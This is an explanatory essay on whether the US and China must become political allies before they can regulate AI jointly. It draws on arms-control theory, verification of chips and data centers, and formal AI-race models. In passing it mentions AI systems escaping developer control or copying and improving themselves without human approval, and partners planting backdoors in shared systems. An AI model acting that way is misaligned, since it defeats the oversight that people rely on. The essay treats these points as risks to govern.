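# US-China political alignment as a condition for joint AI regulation

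## The claim and what would count for or against it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as a lasting competitor and a possible military threat. Many people assume that the two countries would have to become political partners, perhaps as close as the members of the NATO military alliance, before they could regulate AI jointly. Joint regulation means rules that two or more states adopt together, from shared principles to limits that inspectors check.

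The claim is that joint AI regulation requires political alignment between the US and China, and that relations between states change too slowly for the two countries to align before AI becomes too dangerous or too widespread to control.

Both ideas appear in print, usually in softer form. Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* (2025) that geopolitical issues are "likely too entrenched" for the two countries to promote harmonious global AI governance. Hine still saw some room for engagement because each country depends on the other's supplies. Nvidia, an American company, held 92 percent of the market for the processors that AI runs on, while China processed about 90 percent of rare earth minerals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that relations are getting worse while AI development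 may start to accelerate itself, so too little time or goodwill may remain once governments agree on how large the risks are. This concern is about goodwill running out rather than building up too slowly. If relations are in decline, waiting for friendship is a bad plan, and rivals should agree on what they can now.

If the United States and China can regulate AI together while they remain rivals, it hardly matters how long political alignment would take.

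Political alignment is the extent to which two states share security interests and support each other. AI researchers use "alignment" differently, to mean the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Two governments that are not politically aligned could still sign an agreement about AI alignment.

### Why these two countries

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) attributes most global progress in AI to the United States and China together. A rule on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, would leave out much of what it was meant to cover if either country stayed out. The other country would also find the rule hard to keep. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting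 restraint requires some assurance that the others are holding back too.

The alternative to restraint is a race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of one. The other side may win. The race may start a war, for example because neither government can tell how the balance of power is shifting. And both sides may cut corners on safety until people lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. Earlier arms races had the first two dangers but not the third. Because loss of control would harm the winner too, it gives the rivals a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on liking each other.

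Other countries have leverage because a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and the most important of them are in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, initially makes the United States and China the only members of its governing council but leaves room for other states that hold significant power over AI development. A deal between the two might therefore not be enough, but a deal that excluded either one would leave out a leading developer.

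### A scale of political alignment

The degrees of political alignment include, from lowest to highest, enmity, rivalry, détente, partnership and alliance. Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between countries that remain rivals. An alliance is a formal commitment between countries to support each other militarily.

Political scientists have a similar scale, backed by data. *Thinking about Peace* (Diehl 2016) sorts relations between states into severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. States at negative peace are neither close friends nor bitter enemies. At warm peace, the use of force between them is unthinkable, and a security community adds shared institutions and identity, as among many members of the European Union. *Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (Goertz, Diehl and colleagues 2023) turned these categories into a conflict score from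 0 to 1,000. The base score is 750 for severe rivalry, 500 for lesser rivalry, 250 for negative peace and 0 for the two friendliest categories. Recent military confrontations add points.

The two scales do not match exactly, because Diehl's categories describe how states behave and an alliance is something they sign.

| Degree of alignment | How the two states deal with each other | Example | Nearest category in Diehl's scale |
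|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity | As enemies, with frequent or severe violence | India and Pakistan since 1947 | Severe rivalry |
| Rivalry | As competitors and possible threats, with rarer clashes | United States and China after 1972 | Lesser rivalry |
| Détente | As rivals who deliberately lower the tension | United States and Soviet Union in the 1970s | Still a rivalry |
| Partnership | In close cooperation, without a promise of defense | United States and Sweden before Sweden joined NATO in 2024 | Negative or warm peace |
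| Alliance | With a formal promise of military support | United States and United Kingdom | Usually negative peace or better |

Goertz and colleagues classify the United States and China as severe rivals from 1949, when the Communists took power, and as lesser rivals from 1972, when President Nixon visited. Their data stop in 2015, but they suspect the score has risen since, as Washington came to see China as a primary competitor.

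Tensions eased somewhat in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments mean different things by this phrase. Liu compares their accounts of the May summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* and finds that Washington wanted calmer trade, while Beijing wanted respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet left out. Liu calls the result managed rivalry. The Washington summit was friendlier in tone than in substance. Trump was under pressure from both American parties to confront Xi over reports that Beijing had supplied Iran with intelligence for attacks on US troops,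 according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

On the scale, the US and China are rivals with the beginnings of détente. They are two steps below alliance if the détente is real, and three if it isn't.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is an example of what an alliance would involve. Members promise to settle disputes peacefully, to maintain their capacity to resist attack, and to consult whenever one of them feels threatened. Under Article 5, the central promise, they treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each will assist the victim. This wording is looser than its reputation suggests, because each member takes "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also reads the treaty as requiring the allies to agree first that an armed attack has occurred.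 Members share a council, admit newcomers only by unanimous agreement, and may leave on a year's notice. The treaty doesn't oblige them to regulate any technology together. Its closest provision is a promise to seek to eliminate conflict in their economic policies.

NATO can invite only European states to join, so China could not become a member even if everyone wanted it to. "As close as NATO members" is therefore a comparison, and it is vague because some members are much closer than others. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 (NATO 2026). Shortly before the summit, Trump again threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a fellow member, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). Greece and Turkey have both been members since 1952, but Diehl classes them as rivals because of their military confrontations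 over Cyprus and the Aegean Sea. Anyone who says that Washington and Beijing must first become like NATO allies presumably has a pair like the United States and Britain in mind, so the most telling evidence about allies comes from close pairs.

### Five levels of joint regulation

The claim may be true for a joint inspectorate but not for a telephone line, because the two require very different things of a government.

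**Level 1** consists of talks and an incident channel, a direct line for two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use. Each side can still choose how much to disclose.

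**Level 2: shared principles without enforcement.** At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause harm, possibly catastrophic. No one checks whether the signatories act on it.

**Level 3: parallel domestic rules.** Each state regulates its own companies, but the two sets of rules are similar. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents, which they read in the original Chinese and English. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. Documents from both countries, for instance, call for users to know more about the AI systems they are dealing with. However, the finding is now dated. One of the main American documents was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. In July 2025, the US promised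 in its AI plan to cut regulation, while China called in its own plan for more international coordination of it. Similar texts are also limited evidence of joint regulation, because two governments can write similar rules without consulting each other. Parallel rules count as joint regulation only if the governments coordinate them, or if each keeps its own rules because the other does.

**Level 4: verified limits.** Verification means ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Barnett describes a detailed version:

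- States ban the training of AI models above a set amount of computing power.
- They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips so that they go nowhere else.
- Monitoring mechanisms in the hardware show whether anyone is using the chips for banned training.
- States restrict research that would let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.
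- Each state enforces all this at home and lets the others check.

Verification is the contentious part, because a government might have to prove to its main rival that its military sites contain no undeclared AI chips.

**Level 5: a common regulator or laboratory.** The states hand decisions to a body they share. The draft treaty of 2025 falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5, because it has an Executive Council but also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. A common laboratory would go further, since the two countries would build frontier models together.

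A government risks little at levels 1 and 2, because nobody is worse off if the other side ignores a declaration. At level 4, a state gives up something it could have built, and it is left at a disadvantage if the other side cheats. The claim that alignment must come first is therefore most plausible at the highest levels, and an example from the lowest levels doesn't refute it there.

### Three readings of "precondition"

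People who call alignment a precondition may mean that it is *necessary*, so states cannot regulate jointly without it; that it is *sufficient*, so two aligned states will regulate jointly; or only that it is *helpful*, making joint regulation more likely, faster or stricter. Only the first is strictly a precondition. People who draw the comparison with NATO tend to assume sufficiency as well, because they think friendly states would easily agree on regulation.

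The claim is easiest to refute if it means that political alignment is strictly necessary, so that joint regulation never happens without it. One case in which rivals regulated a dangerous technology together would refute it for the level of regulation they reached. The arms treaties of the Cold War are the obvious candidates. One response is to weaken "never" to "hardly ever", which turns the claim into a statement about odds that a single case cannot settle.

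The other is to argue that AI is different, and there are real grounds for that. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Barnett adds that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone. But these are problems of verification, and they make alignment matter indirectly, because a state that cannot check compliance has to rely on trust. At level 4, then, much of the dispute is about whether inspectors could verify compliance.

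A single pair of close allies who failed to agree on common rules would disprove the claim that political alignment is sufficient for joint regulation. Such a case would show that something else is also needed, such as a shared belief that the technology is dangerous, and that even a US-China alliance might leave AI unregulated.

Whether alignment helps is harder to determine because it requires comparing many pairs of states rather than examining a single case. A simple count of agreements would misleadingly make hostility look good for arms control. Rivals have the most reason to limit weapons because they point them at each other, while Britain and the United States have little need for a treaty to cap each other's missiles. A fair comparison has to match pairs with a similar need for rules. It also has to establish whether the agreement or the alignment came first, because an agreement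 can be a cause of better relations as well as a result.

Assessing the part of the claim about time requires comparing how fast relations between states change with how fast AI develops. Goertz and colleagues find that fewer than 1 percent of relationships between states change category in a given year, which suggests that an alliance could take a long time to form. How much this matters depends on how much alignment the rules require. If verified limits need only détente, the two countries are perhaps one category away, and they may already have reached it.

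## Arguments from international relations theory: trust, relative gains and inspection

The case for putting political alignment first rests on three premises: hostile states have no common aim that an agreement could serve, each worries that the other will gain more from a deal, and neither can admit the inspectors needed to check compliance, because they would also see sensitive information unrelated to violations. Theorists developed these arguments about battleships and missiles long before diplomats discussed AI, and other theorists offered counterarguments.

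### Gray's arms control paradox

The best-known version of the first premise comes from *House of Cards* (1992) by Colin Gray, a British-born strategist whose work influenced the US Defense Department. Gray argued that states need arms control because they might fight each other, but the more motivated they are to fight, the less interest they have in serious limits. Friendly states could easily agree on limits but don't need them. He therefore considered arms control either impossible or unimportant. After reviewing the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the US-Soviet nuclear talks from 1969 onward, he concluded that agreements had followed changes in international relations without influencing them.

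*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne 2020), a fellow strategist's tribute to Gray, argues that political relations and "strategic culture", meaning a country's inherited habits of thinking about force, determine which weapons a state builds and so which limits it would accept. In Gray's words, the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail". Payne adds that Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, came to a similar view, that the political relationship had driven arms control much more than arms control had driven the relationship.

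The argument still has followers. Trachtenberg (2025) applies it to China and Russia in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that both countries build weapons to displace the United States and so have no interest in the stability that Washington wants to preserve. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) praises the book for going beyond Gray's and for tracing the same American illusions through a century of practice. By this reasoning, Beijing would reject any AI limit that preserved an American lead, and Washington would reject any that gave up that lead.

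Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin answered the premise three decades before Gray wrote, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes their view that the essential feature of arms control is "recognition of the common interest", which can exist "even between potential enemies". Both sides could lose a nuclear war, so both had an interest in avoiding one. Jervis notes that this view was surprising because most people thought the superpowers disagreed most about military policy, while Schelling and Halperin thought they had major reasons to cooperate on it.

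Suppose each side's missiles are easy to destroy, so whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage. Although neither side wants war, each has a reason to strike first because it knows the other might strike out of fear. Every precaution by one side also looks to the other like preparation for an attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If both sides protect their missiles, the reason to strike first disappears, and each is safer because its enemy feels safer. In a 1960 essay for the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Schelling presented such measures as part of a sound military policy, not a renunciation of one.

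An AI race could have the same structure. If the first country to build a very powerful system would gain a decisive advantage, each country has a reason to rush, or even to sabotage the other, although both would prefer to go slowly. A rule that reassured each side about the other's progress would benefit both, even if they remained rivals.

Gray's defenders can cite a concession that Jervis made as the Cold War was ending. He credited the unprecedented progress in arms control more to the Soviet Union's liberalization than to technical or intellectual ingenuity. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, replies that restraint in arms can also help to create better relations. An analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the US-Russian relationship found that arms control is possible in both tense and better times.

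Part of this dispute is about the word "unimportant". If critics can call any treaty unimportant after enemies have signed it, no treaty could count against the paradox. A fair test would require defining in advance what counts as an important agreement. The paradox also includes Gray's claim that arms control cannot transform a hostile relationship. He may well have been right, but joint AI regulation could succeed without transforming the relationship between the US and China.

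The paradox fits AI less well than it fits missiles. American missiles threaten China because the two countries are rivals, and if the rivalry ended, so would most of the need for limits. But an AI system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous whoever built it. The United States and Britain don't need to limit each other's warheads, yet both could have good reason to want rules on frontier models. The need for an agreement on this kind of danger doesn't depend on hostility, so the paradox doesn't apply.

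### Relative gains

Even states with a common aim may refuse a deal that helps both of them if it helps the rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favor. Suppose the United States would gain 4 from an AI agreement and China would gain 6. The United States then values the agreement at 4 − 2k, and refuses it if k is greater than 2, even though the agreement would make it better off.

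Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the subject is security rather than prosperity, and when a state can easily turn its gains into power over others. A contest over advanced AI meets all of these conditions. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think political alignment would help, because allies have a low k and can accept unequal gains.

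But the formula doesn't make alignment necessary. If both sides gain equally, the gap between their gains is zero and k drops out, so even bitter enemies can accept a balanced deal. Balance is hard to find in frontier AI, though. A freeze takes away the leading country's lead, while a rule that lets both continue at the same pace preserves it, which the country behind will resent. Neither government can measure the lead very well, so each may suspect that a fair offer is a trick.

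Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the relative-gains problem is worst between two states and shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose two states make a deal that gives each of them 1 point, and each cares only about how far it pulls ahead of the average of all the other states. If they are the only two states, neither pulls ahead. With one outsider, each pulls ahead by half a point, and with eight outsiders by almost 0.9. States that worry about their relative position then have a reason to cooperate, because a state that stays out falls behind those that cooperate.

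The contest over frontier AI is close to the two-state case, which is why agreement is so hard. Relative gains matter less when the danger comes from a third party. If Washington and Beijing agree to keep dangerous models out of the hands of terrorists, for example, both gain an advantage over the terrorists but not over each other. Relative-gains theory therefore implies that the two countries can agree more easily on rules against the spread of dangerous AI than on rules that slow their own progress.

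The worry also fades when the common danger is large. Suppose an agreement that would prevent a disaster is worth 50 to the United States and 52 to China. The gap is still 2, but the United States now refuses only if k is greater than 25. Loss of control over AI could be a danger of this kind. However, leaders act on their own estimates of the danger, so a president who thinks the risk is negligible would still value the agreement at 4 for the United States and 6 for China.

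Robert Jervis had earlier asked what it would take for rivals to go beyond single bargains, in *Security Regimes* (1982). A security regime is a set of rules and norms that lets states hold back because they expect others to do the same. He named four conditions:

- The great powers prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself.
- Each believes that the others value mutual security too.
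- None of them thinks that expansion is the best route to security.
- All of them see war, and the pursuit of security on one's own, as costly.

His best example was the Concert of Europe, in which the powers that had defeated Napoleon, soon joined by France, managed their disputes for some years after 1815. They were not all friends, and the conditions on the list don't include friendship or a promise of defense, but they do require more than a common fear of disaster. Trachtenberg would say that China fails the first and third conditions. Chinese officials could say much the same of the United States, whose export controls on advanced chips are explicitly meant to protect an American advantage in AI. A general AI regime between the two countries therefore looks unlikely for now, though a single balanced rule would not require one.

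### How much inspection is enough

Someone still has to check compliance with the rule. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms deals is what inspectors might learn beyond whether a state is complying. Weapons are expensive, so two states should usually prefer a deal that produces the same balance of power at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating only partly explains why states don't make such deals, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. With enough access there is "no need for trust", even if one side has aggressive aims.

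They built a mathematical model of two states with directly opposed interests. In each period, state A either offers state B a settlement or starts a costly conflict, which may be a war or an arms race. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and it can secretly invest in new weapons. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. B keeps the deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The chance that B's secret program succeeds in a given period is λ, G is what B would gain from having the weapons rather than taking its punishment, and k is now the cost of the program. The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict. B loses its reward if the program succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. If the program hasn't succeeded yet, A detects it with probability τ, and B loses its reward in that case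 too. The factor δ discounts the future.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 20 percent, δ is 0.95, S is 2 and k is 0.1. If G is 5, A has to detect at least 31 percent of secret programs in each period to deter B from cheating. If G is 10, A has to detect about 93 percent. A technology that could decide the balance of power therefore needs much closer monitoring than one that only shifts it a little, which makes limits on frontier AI harder to enforce.

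The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the more A sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and at some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is workable when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman also prove, in a result they call counterintuitive, that if inspections revealed violations and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A would discover any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

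In this model, political relations matter mainly because they affect how the inspecting state would use what it learns. Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, and it was also helping his opponents to overthrow him. The palaces that inspectors needed to search were where Saddam lived, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a weapons program could therefore also have told his enemies how to reach him. Saddam obstructed them, Washington took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded a country that had suspended its programs years before. Better relations would have helped, but it would have been enough for Washington to stop trying to overthrow him, which is far short of an alliance.

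In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because they could check compliance from outside. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

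This comparison is awkward for Gray, who used the same treaties as evidence. Relations between the great powers were the same for ships and aircraft, so they can't explain why the agreement on ships succeeded and the one on aircraft failed. They may still explain why the naval treaties ended, since Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home. It seems that states agree on a limit partly because they can easily check it, and that how long the limit lasts depends partly on politics.

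Coe and Vaynman's evidence is limited because they chose the cases themselves, although these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Fear of spies can also be an excuse for refusing inspections. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power, and then accepted inspections.

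### Data centers, chips and model weights

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply similar reasoning to 24 military technologies and reach a pessimistic conclusion about AI. They ask how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widespread it is in the military and the economy.

| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
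| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles | Inspections are risky, but states often need few: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections, but can tolerate them: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites |

In the dead zone, states need close inspections, but these would reveal too much. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, for example, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in this category, and they expect military AI to fall into it too. An algorithm for aiming missiles may look much like one for sorting parcels, and a government that revealed the code of one system might give away how many others work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating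 how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states would then discover violations only after the damage was done.

Their verdict is persuasive for military software but less clearly right for a limit on training frontier models, because inspectors could look at the equipment instead of the code. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they concentrate on the plants that produce bomb material. Whether a workable middle exists therefore depends on what the rule limits.

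Data centers are the most promising target for inspection. The largest are big and use a great deal of electricity, so a rival can find many of them without permission. It can't see from outside what the chips are computing, so it needs either inspectors or monitoring devices. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors could learn about a site's security systems and the weaknesses of its hardware. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this matters least where a private company owns the site and keeps no military secrets there. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this pattern. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An equivalent AI deal would open commercial data centers to inspection and leave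 out military ones. It would be easier to sign, but a country could cheat by using its military data centers.

Chips are small and easy to move, so a hidden stock is hard to find. But only a few factories make the best ones, so inspectors could count new chips at the source. Chips could also carry mechanisms that report how their owners use them, but Bucknall and colleagues note that designing these mechanisms together might require each side to reveal sensitive details of its hardware. Some proposed devices avoid this problem because they work with any chip. A good precedent is the sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which could recognize a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

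Model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, are the worst case for inspection. Anyone with a copy of them has the model, so a state that showed its weights to a rival would give away what it wanted to protect. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research into ways for a third party to confirm that a company guards its weights properly without seeing them. Such checks would help against theft, but they wouldn't reveal a secret copy of a model that a government had promised to delete.

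Inspection tools were immature when Bucknall and colleagues surveyed them in 2025. Researchers had proposed secure ways to measure how much computing power a developer uses, but this work was at an early stage, and the measuring devices would have to survive deliberate tampering. Inspectors could spot-check chip shipments as a backup. Early methods existed for confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data and for proving that an audit's reported results are accurate. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, was inadequate for language models and for AI agents that deal with people.

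Most of these methods check a state's claims about something it has already declared. They can show that a known data center did what its owner says it did. Undeclared data centers have to be found through espionage and satellite imagery, much as states had to rely on intelligence to find undeclared battleships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

Coe and Vaynman mention three things that could make it easier to verify compliance without endangering the inspected state's security. Better sensors let a state see more without sending inspectors. More open societies are easier to watch from outside, so China, being less open, is a harder partner than Britain would be and has more to lose from inspections. And a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to believe it was neutral, though, and the CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq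 is a discouraging precedent.

### How much trust each level of regulation needs

Trust here means relying on the other side's restraint without being able to verify it. The five levels of joint regulation require very different amounts of trust.

Talks and an incident channel need almost no political alignment. Even Trachtenberg, who thinks that arms control with China must fail, does not object to regular communication. Each side can benefit from what it hears even if it doubts it. The two sides do need a common vocabulary, and Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and which details states should report to whom.

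**Shared principles** need no more trust than talks, since nobody enforces them.

Parallel domestic rules need a little trust. A safety rule may slow a country's companies, so its government has to believe that the other side enforces its rule too. But many rules are worth having whatever the rival does. A country that makes its companies protect their model weights from thieves is safer even if the other country has no such rule.

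States can cooperate on safety without shared laws. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which states do something together, from coordination, in which they pursue a common goal separately. A state that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval could give it to its rival, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive. The United States did something like this in the 1960s when it shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. States can also agree on the result that a safety procedure should achieve and let each government write its own laws. China can go on registering algorithms with its internet regulator while the United States regulates differently. But a shared safety method helps only if developers use it, and in a race they may not.

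Some kinds of safety work are riskier to share than others. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of this work on whether cooperating in them could advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

| Area of cooperation | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
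| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest because they mostly record what is already common knowledge. The particular danger in verification research is that a state helping to design the monitoring system could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Evaluations are more sensitive because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon involves knowledge that no government wants to share, and the techniques testers use to bring out a model's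 full abilities can also make it more useful.

These ratings are expert judgments, and all 22 authors gave affiliations in Europe or North America. Experts in Beijing might rank the areas differently. Still, the authors rated no area worse than moderate. They didn't weigh the benefits, so the safest area may not be the most useful.

Siddiqui and colleagues approached the choice of topics from the other direction and asked where the two countries already agree. From their documents they collected 241 Chinese and 189 American passages on particular risks and policies, and they used the overlap between them to recommend four kinds of dialogue:

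- Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups.
- Standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products.
- Industry groups would work on labels for AI-generated content.
- Academics and other unofficial experts would compare newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power.

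The first recommendation conflicts less than it seems to with the ranking by Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluations one of the riskier areas. Two governments can agree on which dangers to test for, and on what result should count as alarming, without showing each other the tests. They need to discuss this because they don't yet mean the same thing by a dangerous capability. One Chinese safety benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while President Biden's order called for assessing how much AI would add to a weapon maker's abilities.

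Siddiqui and colleagues found more agreement about risks than about remedies. The overlap was weak on input controls, which restrict the data and computing power that developers use and would include a verified limit on training. The researchers caution that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. In this case, the most valuable subject may well be one on which the two countries agree little so far.

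**Verified limits** require less trust than their high stakes suggest, because inspection is a substitute for trust. Each side needs confidence that it would catch serious cheating in time, and that the other won't use inspections to prepare an attack or steal technology. Détente helps with the second concern, because a government that isn't planning a confrontation has less use for the secrets it learns. The two sides still have to trust each other about anything inspectors can't verify, which currently includes much of what happens to model weights.

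Domestic politics can still prevent a deal that both governments could verify. Perkovich argues that negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders expect a compromise with a foreign adversary to hurt them more at home than it benefits them. In the United States, military leaders usually have to endorse an arms treaty, and they often want funding for other weapons in return. An AI treaty might require similar concessions to both the Pentagon and the AI companies.

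The demand for political alignment is most convincing for **a common regulator or laboratory**. A regulator that can order a halt to training takes a national security decision away from a government. A joint laboratory seems to solve the problem of relative gains, since both countries would get the same model at the same time. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest version, a shared computing cluster for safety research, and compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Space Station. They warn that even there a partner could insert backdoors or use the computers for harmful purposes, though this would be harder to hide on a shared system.

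A joint laboratory for frontier models would add two difficulties. Each country's researchers would take home what they had learned, so if relations broke down, both governments would have more advanced programs and no agreement to restrain them. Equal ownership also wouldn't keep the countries equal if one were secretly building a better model elsewhere. The partners would therefore need the inspections of level 4, to verify that neither had a second laboratory, before they could safely share anything at level 5.

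## Formal models of AI races and hostility

Hostility can make AI more dangerous even when nobody is negotiating a treaty, because it affects how much risk each side takes to stay ahead. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models represent hostility as a number, which they can vary to see how the danger changes. In most of the models, less hostility makes a race safer. But in several, hostile rivals can also hold back, and in one, even the prospect of the worst catastrophe deters nobody.

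### The enmity model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

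A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Cutting corners on safety can decide the race when μ is small, but when μ is large the more capable team usually wins whatever it does about safety.

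Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

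The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(en). If that number is 1 or more, they take every precaution. The risk of disaster is therefore

risk = 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, and zero otherwise.

With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero, which would make détente look like a full solution.

However, this result depends on ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were this ignorant because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That no longer describes the United States and China well, because their companies release models that anyone can test.

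If every team knows every capability, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can afford that much safety and no more. A close race is therefore a dangerous one. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is

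risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e,

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams and μ = 1, the three cases compare as follows.

| What each team knows | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

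The United States and China are somewhere between the last two rows, and probably closer to the last, because each can examine the other's released models but not its unreleased ones. Halving enmity would then reduce the risk a good deal but still leave it frighteningly high. With public capabilities, the formula for this example simplifies to e − e²/3, where e is enmity, so even an enmity of 0.1 leaves a risk of about 10 percent. The risk begins to fall as soon as enmity does, but there is no level of friendship at which the race suddenly becomes safe.

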